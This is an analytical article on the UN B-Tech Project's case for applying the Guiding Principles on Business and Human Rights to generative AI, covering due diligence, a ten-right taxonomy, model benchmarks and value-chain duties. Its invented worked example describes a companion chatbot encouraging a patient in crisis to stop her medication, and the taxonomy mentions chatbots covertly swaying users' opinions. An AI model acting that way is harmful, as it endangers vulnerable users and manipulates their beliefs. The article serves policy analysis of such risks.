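# The UN B-Tech Project's case for applying the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to generative AI

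## The Guiding Principles and the B-Tech Project

The B-Tech Project is a programme of the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) that works out what human rights standards mean for technology companies. In November 2023 it published three papers on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. In them, B-Tech argues that the worst harms of generative AI are harms to human rights, and that AI companies therefore already have a responsibility under the UN's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) to find, prevent and repair them.

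The Guiding Principles grew out of a gap in international law. Human rights treaties bind States but, with few exceptions, place no direct legal obligations on companies, even though a company can poison a town's water or give a government the data it needs to track down dissidents. In 2005 the UN Commission on Human Rights asked for a special representative to clarify the responsibilities of States and companies, and John Ruggie, a professor at Harvard, was appointed. According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions About the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2014), Ruggie held 47 consultations and expert meetings over six years. He presented a three-part framework in 2008, then developed it into 31 principles, each with a short commentary. The UN Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body on human rights, endorsed them on 16 June 2011.

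The first ten principles concern States. A State must protect people within its territory or jurisdiction from abuse by others, including companies, by taking appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it. This is a standard of conduct, so a State is not responsible for every abuse a company commits, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take those steps. Governments have considerable freedom in choosing these steps. Ruggie advised a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. For example, a government might enforce its privacy and labour laws, require some companies to report on human rights and offer guidance to the rest.

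Principles 11 to 24 concern companies, which should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they are involved in. The minimum list of rights includes those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, the two international covenants of 1966 that turned the Declaration into treaty law, and the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work. Ruggie did not draw up a shorter list for each industry, because a company can affect almost any right. A company can undermine even the right to a fair trial, which is aimed at States, by interfering with witnesses.

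The last seven principles concern access to remedy. Remedy means putting right a harm, whether by apology, restitution, compensation, a fine or an injunction against repeating it. States must make sure that victims can obtain it, chiefly through the courts but also through bodies such as ombudspersons and national human rights institutions. Companies should set up or join complaint procedures. These procedures have to be known to the people they are for, follow a clear timetable and lead to outcomes consistent with human rights. Companies should not use them to stop anyone from going to court.

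### What "responsibility" means

States have a *duty* to protect human rights and companies have a *responsibility* to respect them. The United Nations FAQ explains that the word "responsibility" is meant to show that current international human rights law does not generally impose this obligation on companies directly. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty that States can ratify, and they create no new law. National law largely determines whether a company is liable for a given harm.

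The UN Human Rights Office nonetheless denies that the standard is "just voluntary", and its reasons differ in strength. Many States have written parts of the responsibility into domestic law. Companies also put it into contracts with suppliers and clients, which courts can usually enforce. These legal constraints are real, but each applies only to what its statute or contract covers. The Office also points to the "court of public opinion", meaning the employees, customers, communities and investors who can penalize a company for its failures. This pressure probably affects a famous brand more than a little-known supplier.

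The standard applies regardless of what governments do. A company has the same responsibility in a country that protects rights badly as in one that protects them well, and obeying local law is not enough to meet it. Where local law conflicts with human rights, for instance by restricting free expression, the company should honour the principles behind those rights as far as it can and be able to show its efforts. It might protest against a government demand or seek an exemption. A company also cannot make up for harm with good works. The Office's guide for businesses, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), rules out any human rights equivalent of a carbon offset.

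### Human rights due diligence

Ruggie's formula was that companies need to "know and show" that they respect human rights. A company begins with a public policy commitment, approved at its most senior level. It then carries out human rights due diligence, a continuing process that Principle 17 defines and the next four principles describe step by step:

1. The company assesses the harms it may cause or already has a part in (Principle 18). It draws on human rights expertise and consults the people it could harm, directly where possible. It does this again before a product launch or a move into a new market, when conditions around it change, and at intervals in between.
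2. It acts on what it has found (Principle 19). Someone at the right level takes charge, with the budget and authority to do something about it. Potential harms call for prevention or mitigation; harms that have already happened call for remedy.
3. It tracks whether its response is working (Principle 20), using both numbers and qualitative evidence, and listening to people outside the company as well as its own staff.
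4. It communicates what it has done (Principle 21), in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate. Companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm should publish formal reports.

Due diligence under the Guiding Principles is concerned with risks to people. A company can make it part of its ordinary risk management only if that system covers more than risks to the company itself. Due diligence should start early, because the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risk before any work begins. A company with too many suppliers and customers to examine them all may start with the areas where the risk to people is greatest. Good due diligence should help a company defend itself against legal claims, but Ruggie warned companies not to assume that it would fully absolve them.

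### Involvement, leverage and severity

What a company should do about a harm depends first on how it came to be involved. It may *cause* the harm, as a restaurant does when it routinely discriminates against customers by race. It may *contribute* to the harm, as a retailer does when it changes an order at the last minute but keeps the old price and deadline, pushing its supplier to break labour standards to deliver. Or the harm may be *directly linked* to the company's operations, products or services through a business relationship, without the company having contributed to it. The United Nations guide gives the example of a clothing retailer whose supplier, in breach of contract, passes embroidery on to children working at home.

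A company that causes a harm should stop it and provide remedy. One that contributes to a harm should end its own contribution, press the others involved to reduce the remaining harm, and take part in the remedy. A company that is only directly linked to a harm has to try to prevent or reduce it, and may choose to provide remedy but does not have to.

The distinction between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it therefore matters a great deal, but it is not always clear. The Office's 2014 FAQ gives a bank's financing of a construction project that *will entail* forced evictions as an example of contributing. The 2012 guide gives a loan to a business that evicts communities *in breach of agreed standards* as an example of a direct link. These examples are consistent, since eviction is part of the project the bank agreed to fund in the first, while the borrower broke the agreement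 in the second. But a real lender could easily fall somewhere between them, and whether it owed the evicted families anything would depend on what it knew and what it did about it.

Leverage is a company's ability to change the conduct of another party that does harm. It affects what the company can reasonably do, not whether the company is responsible. In drafting the Guiding Principles, Ruggie left out the older idea that a company is responsible for everything within its "sphere of influence". A company should use any leverage it has and, if it has none, try to gain some by offering the other party training or incentives, or by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account whether leaving would itself harm people. The hardest case is a supplier that the company cannot replace. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company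 needs to see change before deciding whether to leave. As long as it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse and accept the consequences of the relationship.

Few companies can address every harm at once, so under Principle 24 they should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to repair. Severity has three elements. Scale is the gravity of the harm, scope is the number of people affected, and irremediability is the difficulty of restoring them to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Financial compensation affects irremediability only to the extent that it can bring about that restoration. One element can be enough, so a grave injury to a single person may be severe. Conventional risk assessment roughly multiplies the size of a loss by its likelihood. Under the Guiding Principles, likelihood matters less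 than severity and is used mainly to decide what to address first. Severity also matters more than company size in determining how elaborate a company's procedures should be. For example, a mineral trader with fewer than ten staff needs serious procedures if it buys from a conflict zone.

### The B-Tech Project

The UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) launched B-Tech in 2019 to apply the Guiding Principles to technology. *Business and Human Rights in Technology Project* (Internet Governance Forum, 2019), the Office's description of a session at that year's forum, lists harms that had become clear, including hate speech that fed ethnic conflict, the livestreaming of the Christchurch terrorist attack, state surveillance, and discrimination by algorithms in hiring and criminal justice. Governments and companies were starting to respond, but the Office worried that their responses would be piecemeal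 and out of line with international standards. After informal consultations that spring, OHCHR (2019) invited written comments on a draft plan in August. The final version, OHCHR's *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019), rests on the premise that the three parts of the Guiding Principles can clarify what States and companies each have to do about digital technology.

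*Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business* (Roehrl, 2024) lists ten papers that followed between July 2020 and May 2021. They include two introductory papers, two on "end use" (what customers do with a product once they have it), four on remedy, and one on the State's duty to protect.

The remaining paper, OHCHR's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks*, makes the most pointed argument of those early years, that harm can be built into the way a company makes its money. A social media company may design its systems to promote whatever keeps people on the site, because that brings in advertising revenue, and the same design spreads inflammatory and abusive posts even if nobody intended it. The Office compared this to fast fashion, where the promise of the latest clothes at very low prices puts so much pressure on suppliers that they struggle to guarantee basic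 labour rights. It said such companies should first try to reduce the harm within their existing model, and change the model if they cannot. Investors have a responsibility too, since they supply the capital.

OHCHR B-Tech's *An introduction to the UN Guiding Principles in the age of technology* (2020) addresses why a framework from 2011 should suit new technology. Ruggie had traced the problem of business and human rights to "governance gaps", in which economic forces outgrow a society's capacity to manage the damage they do. B-Tech saw the same gap opening between societies and fast-moving technology. The analogy explains why a standard is needed, but it does not show that the Guiding Principles will work as well for software as for factories and mines.

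B-Tech's work consists of guidance, advice and discussion. Its main forum for companies is the Community of Practice, which started in May 2021. OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech launches Community of Practice with tech company representatives* (2021) describes a small group that meets in confidence with B-Tech staff and outside experts. Member companies nominate two people each, attend all the core sessions and send a senior executive to a yearly dialogue with the High Commissioner, according to OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021). Twelve companies took part in 2021. The public gets briefing notes and case studies that do not name the company. Confidentiality presumably makes companies more candid, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether membership changes what companies do.

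Other parts of the project are more open. UN Today lists public webinars for technology companies, a tool that helps institutional investors question companies about their business models, and a working group of civil society organisations and companies. The project also has a branch for Africa, and a guidance tool for policymakers was in preparation.

### The generative AI papers

B-Tech first set out its position on generative AI in a statement of September 2023, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023) reproduces in part. It called for due diligence across the whole value chain, meaning everyone with a part in an AI product, from suppliers of data and computing to the final users. Two months later came the full argument, after six months of research and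 consultation, in three papers that the UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced together:

- *Advancing Responsible Development and Deployment of Generative AI*, subtitled *The value proposition of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, is the foundational paper, and applies the Guiding Principles to governments and to companies along the value chain.
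- *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* is a supplement that sorts the possible harms under ten human rights, with examples.
- *Overview Company Practice Human Rights and Responsible AI* describes what companies were already doing.

B-Tech led the work with support from BSR, Shift and the Global Network Initiative, which advise on or promote corporate respect for human rights. The papers were published before B-Tech's generative AI summit in Geneva on 30 November 2023, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024).

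The taxonomy first appeared with the other two in November 2023, but many copies are dated May 2024, and Lazzaro (2024) described it as recent in a June 2024 *Fortune* article, *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*. B-Tech's guidance on the value chain is part of the foundational paper. The similarly titled study by Hoh, Nigam and colleagues (2025), *Human Rights Across the Generative AI Value Chain*, is a separate assessment by BSR.

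## Ten human rights that generative AI puts at risk

B-Tech's argument depends first on the claim that the most significant harms of generative AI are harms to human rights. The project's *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* sets out to show that they are.

### Why rights rather than "safe" or "ethical" AI

B-Tech gives six reasons for talking about rights. Human rights are norms that States have agreed on internationally. They come with existing duties for States and responsibilities for companies. They direct attention to outcomes that affect a person's basic dignity, and they supply a ready list of harms to check a system against. Rights are also closer to the experience of people at risk, and more specific, than words such as "safe", "fair", "responsible" or "ethical". Movements and institutions already exist to defend them and to work out what they mean in new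 settings. When it announced the papers, B-Tech added that rights give different groups a shared language.

The existing duties are the best of these reasons. A company that promises "ethical" AI can decide what that means and revise it later, but it cannot redefine the right to privacy. At an Internet Governance Forum session in June 2025, Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of the advocacy group Women@TheTable called ethical principles "very a la carte" and contrasted them with international human rights law, to which she said everybody has agreed (Digital Watch, *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management*, 2025). A developer can still dispute what a right requires in a particular case, but both sides must argue from the same text.

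A focus on human rights may also change what researchers study. Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues argued in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) that AI researchers had written a great deal about models' formal properties and biases but needed to better understand the harm models do to people. An engineer can improve a model's fairness score without knowing whether the change helps anyone.

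The appeal to basic dignity is weaker. B-Tech suggests that rights identify the outcomes that cross a threshold of seriousness, but it gives no test for where that threshold lies, and some of its own examples seem to fall below it. For instance, it lists spam written with generative AI under the right to own property, but most spam is only a nuisance, even though a convincing phishing email can ruin somebody. The appeal to international agreement also needs some care. Prabhakaran and colleagues, who favour the approach, point out that human rights have a history, that their meaning changes and that politics affects how people apply them. Two governments can both accept a right to free expression and still disagree about what they may censor.

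### The ten rights

B-Tech lists the rights in the order they appear in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The table gives the main articles of the Declaration behind each right and one example of the risk.

| Right | Universal Declaration | Example of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | Articles 3 and 5 | A chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in a mental health crisis |
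| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | Articles 2 and 7 | A model works badly in languages that are scarce in its training data |
| Privacy | Article 12 | A hacker extracts personal information from a model's training data |
| Owning property | Articles 17 and 27(2) | A developer trains a model on writers' work without their consent |
| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | Articles 18 and 19 | A chatbot that imitates a human sways a user's opinions unnoticed |
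| Freedom of expression and access to information | Article 19 | Someone uses fabricated content to harass a journalist into silence |
| Taking part in public affairs | Article 21 | A fake video of a candidate misleads voters |
| Work and gaining a living | Article 23 | A company replaces its illustrators with an image generator |
| Rights of the child | Article 25(2) | Someone uses an image generator to make child sexual abuse material |
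| Culture, art and science | Article 27(1) | Output modelled on dominant cultures crowds out the work of minorities |

Each entry has the same three parts. The privacy entry first summarises why generative AI adds to the risk: some developers train models on vast amounts of text scraped from the internet, users type private information into prompts, and the models can produce convincing falsehoods about real people. It then gives the relevant law, a sentence from Article 12 that covers honour and reputation as well as privacy, and ends with seven examples, several with footnotes to press reports or studies. B-Tech calls these real-world examples but writes that most of them "may" happen, so readers have to check the footnotes to learn which harms had already occurred.

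B-Tech adds that these harms are often most severe for people already at risk, including women and girls, and that some may be worse in the Global South. For example, models perform worse in less common languages. B-Tech treats this as a possible form of discrimination, and it also limits what speakers of those languages can find out and express.

### How one deepfake affects several rights

Suppose someone uses a video generator three days before an election to fake footage of a candidate accepting a bribe. The video attacks her honour and reputation, which Article 12 protects. Voters who believe it form opinions based on a lie, and others may find it harder to tell genuine reporting from fabrication, so the video threatens freedom of opinion and access to information. If it keeps voters at home or changes how they vote, it also interferes with their right to take part in public affairs.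 A sexualised version would add psychological harm and discrimination, and B-Tech notes that women face a heightened risk of such abuse. If the candidate then stops speaking in public, she also loses some of her freedom of expression.

Preventing the harm can itself restrict a right. A developer that blocks every realistic image of a politician would stop the bribery video but also satire, and B-Tech lists overbroad moderation among the risks to free expression. Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) lets a State restrict expression to protect the rights or reputations of others, but only by law and only when necessary. It allows no such restriction on holding an opinion. States wrote these rules for themselves, and a company's content policy is not a law, so a developer can apply them only by analogy. Still, it is more useful to ask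 whether a ban is necessary and whom it protects than whether it is "responsible".

### Old risks and new ones

Many of these risks are older than generative AI. B-Tech distinguishes between earlier risks that generative AI has altered or made worse and harms that have appeared in new forms. Surveillance is an older risk that has grown. Governments monitored social media long before ChatGPT, but language models make it much easier to analyse and summarise huge numbers of posts. Automated discrimination is also an older risk, seen earlier in software that predicts crime or reoffending. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, without anyone intending it, that is closer to a new kind of harm.

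The line between old and new risks is blurry. Forgers doctored photographs for more than a century before deepfakes, and much of what has changed is how cheaply and quickly they can do it. The distinction is still useful because a company facing an old risk can learn from existing law and past cases, but it may have to work out from scratch who a new risk could hurt and how.

B-Tech concludes with emerging risks that it thought might become some of the most serious, including generative models that people link together to act autonomously and the use of generative AI in armed conflict. The first is no longer a distant prospect, since AI agents were working in large teams by late 2026. Most of B-Tech's examples concern text and images that a person requests, so they give a company less help with an agent that takes a series of actions on its own. Armed conflict is further complicated because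 international humanitarian law applies alongside human rights law.

### Problems with the list

B-Tech claims that the *most significant* harms are harms to human rights, but it does not rank or measure the harms in its taxonomy. Child sexual abuse material gets no more prominence than targeted advertising. The Guiding Principles' severity test would separate the two, but B-Tech does not apply it here. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* includes a method for prioritizing harms. The taxonomy does show that people can describe many harms of generative AI as harms to rights, which is not very surprising given how broad the rights are.

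B-Tech's list omits some important rights. It covers health only within freedom from physical and psychological harm, and it leaves out education, although students were among the early users of chatbots. It also leaves out the right to seek asylum. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) cites reporting that errors in AI translation had led to the rejection of refugees' applications. B-Tech acknowledges that its list is not comprehensive. But Ruggie had deliberately avoided short lists of this kind, and a company that used B-Tech's ten rights as a checklist could overlook others.

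In its entry on property, B-Tech suggests that training a model on protected works without the authors' consent can in itself harm their right to property and their material interests. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that interprets the covenant on those rights, takes a narrower view. Its *General Comment No. 17 (2005)* (2006) warns against equating intellectual property with the human right of authors. States grant intellectual property rights mainly to encourage invention and creativity, usually for a limited time, and owners can sell them. The human right belongs only to authors, as individuals or groups, so a company that owns a copyright cannot claim it. It covers recognition as the author, protection against damaging distortion of the work, and the material interests that allow an author an adequate standard of living. A State might satisfy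 the material part with a one-time payment.

On this view, an illustrator who loses her income because a model imitates her drawings may have a human rights complaint, while a publisher in a dispute over licence fees has a copyright complaint. B-Tech stays fairly close to the Committee's position by referring mostly to "original authors". The Committee also accepts that authors' material interests are closely linked to the right to property, and it wants States to ensure adequate compensation when unauthorized use does authors unreasonable harm. The entry therefore has a sound basis, as long as readers don't take it to mean that every copyright infringement is a human rights abuse.

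Three of the taxonomy's legal citations are also wrong. B-Tech attributes a sentence about "the best attainable state of physical and mental health" to Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which concerns recognition as a person before the law. The sentence comes from Article 16 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, as the African Court's text of the charter confirms. B-Tech also attributes a ban on religious coercion to Article 18 of the Universal Declaration, but the ban is in Article 18(2) of the Covenant. Finally, B-Tech dates the UN General Assembly resolution *Calling of an International Conference on Freedom of Information* to 1949, but the Assembly adopted it on 14 December 1946.

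These errors do not remove any right from the list. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, for instance, protects the right to health. The errors still matter because the African Charter, as a regional treaty, cannot show worldwide agreement, and because B-Tech had presented precision as a benefit of using human rights.

### Effects on whole societies

At the 2025 forum session, Richard Wingfield of BSR (recorded as "Ringfield") asked whether an approach based on individual rights could capture AI's largest effects. He thought the approach was necessary but expected many of those effects to fall on societies rather than individuals. His examples were the loss or transformation of jobs and the changes that generative AI is forcing on education.

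The panel accepted much of this. Elina Thorström of the telecoms group Telenor agreed that considering human rights was "definitely not enough". Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance replied that people were already reinterpreting rights for groups, for instance as group privacy or a community's rights over its data. But she also said social media had shown the need to assess effects on society.

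Human rights law already recognises some group rights. Article 1 of the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights gives all peoples a right of self-determination, and Article 27 protects the right of minorities to enjoy their culture together. Wingfield's two examples also involve recognised individual rights, to education and to work, though B-Tech's list includes only the right to work. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) adds, in its summary of an essay on human rights and AI governance, that protecting individuals also benefits society, because free, healthy and well-educated people are more willing to care about the common good.

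It would not be enough, though, to show that society gains when individuals have rights.

 

If synthetic text makes every reader slightly less sure what to believe, no single reader has much to complain about, but the country may struggle to hold a meaningful election. B-Tech mentions the erosion of public trust, mainly as something that may later damage people's rights. An assessor who looks only for identifiable victims could easily miss this erosion while it is happening.

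Human rights also do not cover harm to animals and other non-human life. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that such harm matters, but argue that insisting on human rights does not mean that nothing else counts.

### Measuring the risk

Raman and colleagues tried to supply some of the measurement that the taxonomy lacks. In their three-step method, an evaluator picks a task in which a model's output could affect someone's rights, designs measures of how grave, widespread and likely the harm is, and interprets the results for each right. Whether anyone could repair the harm depends on the organisation using the model, so the evaluator considers this only at the last step.

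They tested the method on news headlines about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Claude Sonnet 3.7, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and LLaMA 4 Maverick, all since superseded, wrote headlines for articles from 14 outlets, using 12 versions of the instructions. Of these headlines, 53.3% explicitly corrected the claim, 28.2% did so implicitly and 18.5% did not correct it. Claude left the claim uncorrected least often (13.8%) and LLaMA most often (24.8%). But 72.8% of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned the ethnicity of the people targeted, the highest rate of the five models. A model that misinforms readers less often may therefore do more damage to a particular group when it does misinform them.

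For freedom of thought, the researchers checked whether a model had changed the political slant of the original headline. It significantly amplified the slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. They still rated the likelihood of harm to this right as high, partly because the models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines had. Another evaluator could reasonably have chosen a lower rating. The keyword method used to sort headlines also matched human labels only 78.6% of the time, which makes small differences between models hard to trust. The study shows that a company can test for a specific harm to a specific right, but the researchers caution that their measures would need substantial changes for use in medicine, law or education.

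*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy, Kraft-Buchman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can reason about human rights law. This ability matters if companies or officials use models to help assess the harm in a model's output, though the test does not measure that harm. The scenarios were about the right to water, and one described an informal settlement whose communal taps often run dry. Models had to identify the kind of violation, choose the applicable rule, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies.

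In May 2026 the team ran four models, repeating the questions up to five times. Gemini 3 scored 57.7% overall, GPT-5 53.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 50.8% and the much smaller Qwen 3.5-9B 33.9%. The models were better at choosing a rule (Claude scored 77.4%) than at ranking rules (the best score was 24%). They also had trouble identifying violations, and a mistake at that early step can spoil the rest of an analysis.

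The questions may account for some of the errors. Expert reviewers gave the questions on identifying violations passing ratings only about 73% of the time, and three scenarios received no expert ratings. The scores for remedies are the least reliable. When two people judged 40 of the models' answers as pass or fail, they agreed hardly more often than chance would predict.

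## What each company in the AI value chain is asked to do

B-Tech's foundational paper addresses all the companies involved in a generative AI product. For a chatbot, one company may collect the data, another train the model, a third build the app and a fourth offer it to the public.

The UN B-Tech Project summarizes its case in three main claims. First, states and companies should focus on how generative AI affects internationally agreed human rights. Second, the Guiding Principles show how to build the several layers of governance that private companies along the value chain need. Third, when developers of advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build products on) carry out thorough human rights due diligence, they give the rest of the chain an important basis for managing risk.

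In a passage that Roehrl quotes, B-Tech also complained that AI governance initiatives "have tended not to incorporate the due diligence expectations" of the Guiding Principles and of the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. In 2022, the UN Human Rights Office had similarly told the UN Human Rights Council that governments' responses to digital technology were reactive and ad hoc.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) counts more than 1,000 AI-related standards and more than 50 governance initiatives based on ethics, responsibility or safety. Principles such as fairness describe a good system without giving a company a procedure to follow, which due diligence does. This criticism is now slightly out of date, because the EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use AI to assess its impact on fundamental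 rights.

### Who is in the chain

B-Tech divides the value chain into three groups. The OECD, in a report that Roehrl summarises, describes who belongs to each:

- **Suppliers of AI knowledge and resources** include content creators, data providers, the people who label data, hardware manufacturers and providers of digital infrastructure.
- **Actors in the AI lifecycle** are the companies, States and research institutions that design, build, test, deploy and monitor a system.
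- **Users and operators** include businesses, investors, States and private individuals.

These groups are very broad. A chipmaker and a novelist are both suppliers, even if the novelist never agreed to supply anything.

B-Tech's emphasis on foundation model developers makes sense because thousands of products can be built on one model. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw can fix it once or warn everyone who builds on the model, while an app builder may not know enough about the model to find the flaw.

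BSR, the consultancy that helped B-Tech with its papers, sorts companies into five groups in its February 2025 assessment. It separates the company that builds a product from the company that offers it to users. This distinction is useful because the two companies know different things.

| Part of the chain | How it can add to a harm | What BSR recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Data suppliers | Selling biased or badly documented data; underpaying the people who label it | Filter out personal data, document datasets in a standard format, and give labellers decent pay and conditions |
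| Foundation model developers | Releasing a model with weak safeguards, overconfident test results or too little information | Set standards for the data they buy, publish the model's risks and test results, and write guidance for those who build on it |
| Downstream developers, who build products on a model | Adding weak safeguards; leaving users no way to report problems | Involve users and subject experts throughout, and put an easy reporting tool in the product |
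| Deployers, who offer the product to customers or staff | Using it in an unsuitable setting; supervising it poorly | Train staff, report problems to the developer, and consider the effect on workers first |
| Individual users | Misusing the product; relying on it too much | No detailed recommendations, since the Guiding Principles address States and companies |

BSR also wants every company to examine the others in its value chain, and to check more than whether a customer is on a sanctions list. A model developer, for instance, might look at a customer's human rights record and at conditions in the country where the customer plans to sell.

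For the assessment, BSR interviewed people from all parts of the industry, consulted academics and civil society organisations, and drew on its own unpublished assessments of generative AI products. It took its list of rights from the Universal Declaration, eight UN treaties and the International Labour Organization's core conventions. It then worked out how each part of the value chain could be connected to the harm in each of six categories of risk.

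BSR's study is more useful for showing what each company can do than for ranking risks. Because the chain affects billions of people in very different situations, BSR judged severity only in general terms and did not analyse likelihood in detail. It also left out hardware and infrastructure suppliers, though it acknowledged that they carry important risks, including the environmental impact of training models. BSR's agreement with B-Tech is not independent confirmation, because its study builds on the B-Tech papers and its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

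### A worked example

The following case is invented. A data company sells a collection of online conversations about mental health. A model developer uses it, along with much other data, to train a general-purpose model. A start-up builds a companion chatbot on that model, and an online clinic offers the chatbot to patients between appointments. A patient in crisis tells the chatbot that she wants to stop taking her medication. The chatbot encourages her and never mentions a doctor or a helpline. She stops abruptly and ends up in intensive care.

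If the data company had warned buyers that the conversations contained bad medical advice and were unsuitable for health products, it would at most be directly linked to the harm and would not have to provide a remedy. It would have little leverage over a clinic it had never dealt with, though it could restrict how future buyers use the data. If it had instead sold the conversations as "clinically reviewed", it would probably have contributed to the harm.

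The model developer had tested how its model responds to people in crisis and found that the safeguards weakened in long conversations. It told its customers, gave them a filter that recognises a crisis and shows a helpline, and required health apps to use it. On BSR's reading of the Guiding Principles, a company that takes adequate precautions against a foreseeable harm is more likely to be directly linked to it than to have contributed to it. The developer therefore probably owes no remedy, though it would have contributed to the harm if it had withheld the test results. It also has the most leverage of the four companies, because it can retrain the model and can threaten to cut off the start-up's access unless the filter is working.

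The start-up had switched the filter off because it interrupted conversations and drove users away. It therefore contributed to the harm, since it knew about the danger and removed the protection against it. BSR reaches the same conclusion about an image generator whose developer does nothing to stop users from making nude pictures of real people. The start-up has to restore the filter and help provide a remedy. It has less leverage over the clinic, but it could refuse to supply clinics that have no staff on call.

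The clinic had offered the chatbot to patients it knew to be vulnerable, without testing it and with nobody on duty at night. BSR expects deployers and users to *cause* harm through generative AI most often, but it uses that word only for conduct that is enough on its own to produce the harm. The clinic's decision combined with the missing filter to do the damage, so "contributed" seems the better description. Either would oblige the clinic to provide remedy. As a paying customer, the clinic can press the start-up for changes, and it can withdraw the chatbot the same day. It also cannot simply blame the start-up. The UN Working Group said in a statement carried by ReliefWeb that businesses "cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities."

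The clinic and the start-up owe the patient remedy. They might apologise, pay for her treatment, compensate her and restore the filter for everyone. BSR recommends a single point of contact so that companies cannot send an injured person back and forth. The clinic is the obvious choice here because the patient already knows it. The model developer may choose to help. National courts decide separately whether any of the four is legally liable.

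If all four companies took sensible precautions and the chatbot still gave the same advice, then on BSR's reasoning each might be only directly linked to the harm, and none would owe the patient anything. BSR points out that companies that act early will have fewer harms to remedy, which is a good incentive. But the patient is just as badly hurt, and she would have to rely on the courts, public services or a company's goodwill.

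### Which risk comes first

Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 users and the start-up can fix only one problem this month. The chatbot gives vaguer answers to the 20,000 users who write in a minority language, which may amount to discrimination. It also encourages about five people a year to harm themselves.

A conventional assessor might give the vague answers a gravity of 1 and self-harm a gravity of 1,000. Multiplying by the number of people affected gives 20,000 for the language problem and 5,000 for self-harm, so the language problem would come first. Under the Guiding Principles, self-harm comes first because it may kill someone or injure them for life, which no later improvement to the chatbot can undo. Better answers would largely remedy the harm to users who received vague ones. The start-up should still fix the language problem afterwards.

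This ranking is easy because one harm is much graver and harder to repair. A leak of 100,000 people's conversations about their mental health would be more difficult to rank, since nobody can make those conversations private again. The Guiding Principles do not include a formula for weighing the number of people affected against the gravity of the harm.

### Where the method strains

The example was also easy because anyone could foresee that people in distress would talk to a companion chatbot. The uses of a foundation model are harder to predict because there are so many, and many are undecided when the developer trains it. A safeguard that suits one product may also make another less useful. BSR gives the example of a death threat, which is inappropriate in a children's learning app but may be acceptable in a tool for writing fiction. A model that blocks all toxic language may be of little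 use to content moderators.

BSR concludes that comprehensive mitigation at the foundation model level may be neither possible nor appropriate, which limits the force of B-Tech's third claim. A model developer's due diligence can inform other companies' due diligence but cannot replace it. The companies closest to the user are often small and have limited expertise. A model developer also has no commercial need to stay in touch with them after the sale, so warnings may never reach the people who need them.

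The risks of open-weight models are even harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model has learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. This is useful because outside researchers can examine the model and companies other than the best-funded laboratories can build on it. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and BSR says the developer can do almost nothing once somebody has removed the safeguards and released the altered model. BSR therefore recommends controlling the risk beforehand, for instance by releasing a model in phases or screening those who want access.

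The categories of involvement are also hard to apply to open models. A company is directly linked to a harm through a business relationship, and an anonymous download hardly counts as one. But a company can contribute to a harm without a business relationship, so it seems more sensible to judge the developer on what it could foresee when it published the weights than on the leverage it has left. Otherwise a company could reduce what the Guiding Principles expect of it by giving up control of its model.

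Some companies fill several roles. For ChatGPT, BSR counts OpenAI as a data supplier, foundation model developer, downstream developer and deployer. BSR advises companies to fit their due diligence to each activity. Combining the roles simplifies some things, because OpenAI cannot blame another company for how ChatGPT is built. However, OpenAI also sells access to its models, so the same flaw could oblige it to provide remedy to someone using ChatGPT but not to someone who suffered the same injury using a customer's app.

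### What States should do

Companies that switch off a safety filter to keep their users will not always correct themselves, so States have a role too. For generative AI, B-Tech asks States for a "smart mix" of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements, backed by consistent policy at home and abroad. In the invented case, a government might require crisis testing by law, publish guidance for clinics and refuse to buy from companies that hide their results.

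B-Tech had been more specific in its statement of September 2023. As the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces it, the statement lists what laws, policies and standards on AI should contain:

- attention to the full range of human rights, since generative AI has so many uses;
- consistent due diligence on the most severe risks;
- coverage of the whole value chain, from suppliers to end uses;
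- incentives and enforcement provisions alongside the rules;
- transparency, and clear rules on the processes companies must follow, including notice, due process and non-discrimination;
- meaningful consultation by governments as well as companies;
- easy and direct access to remedy.

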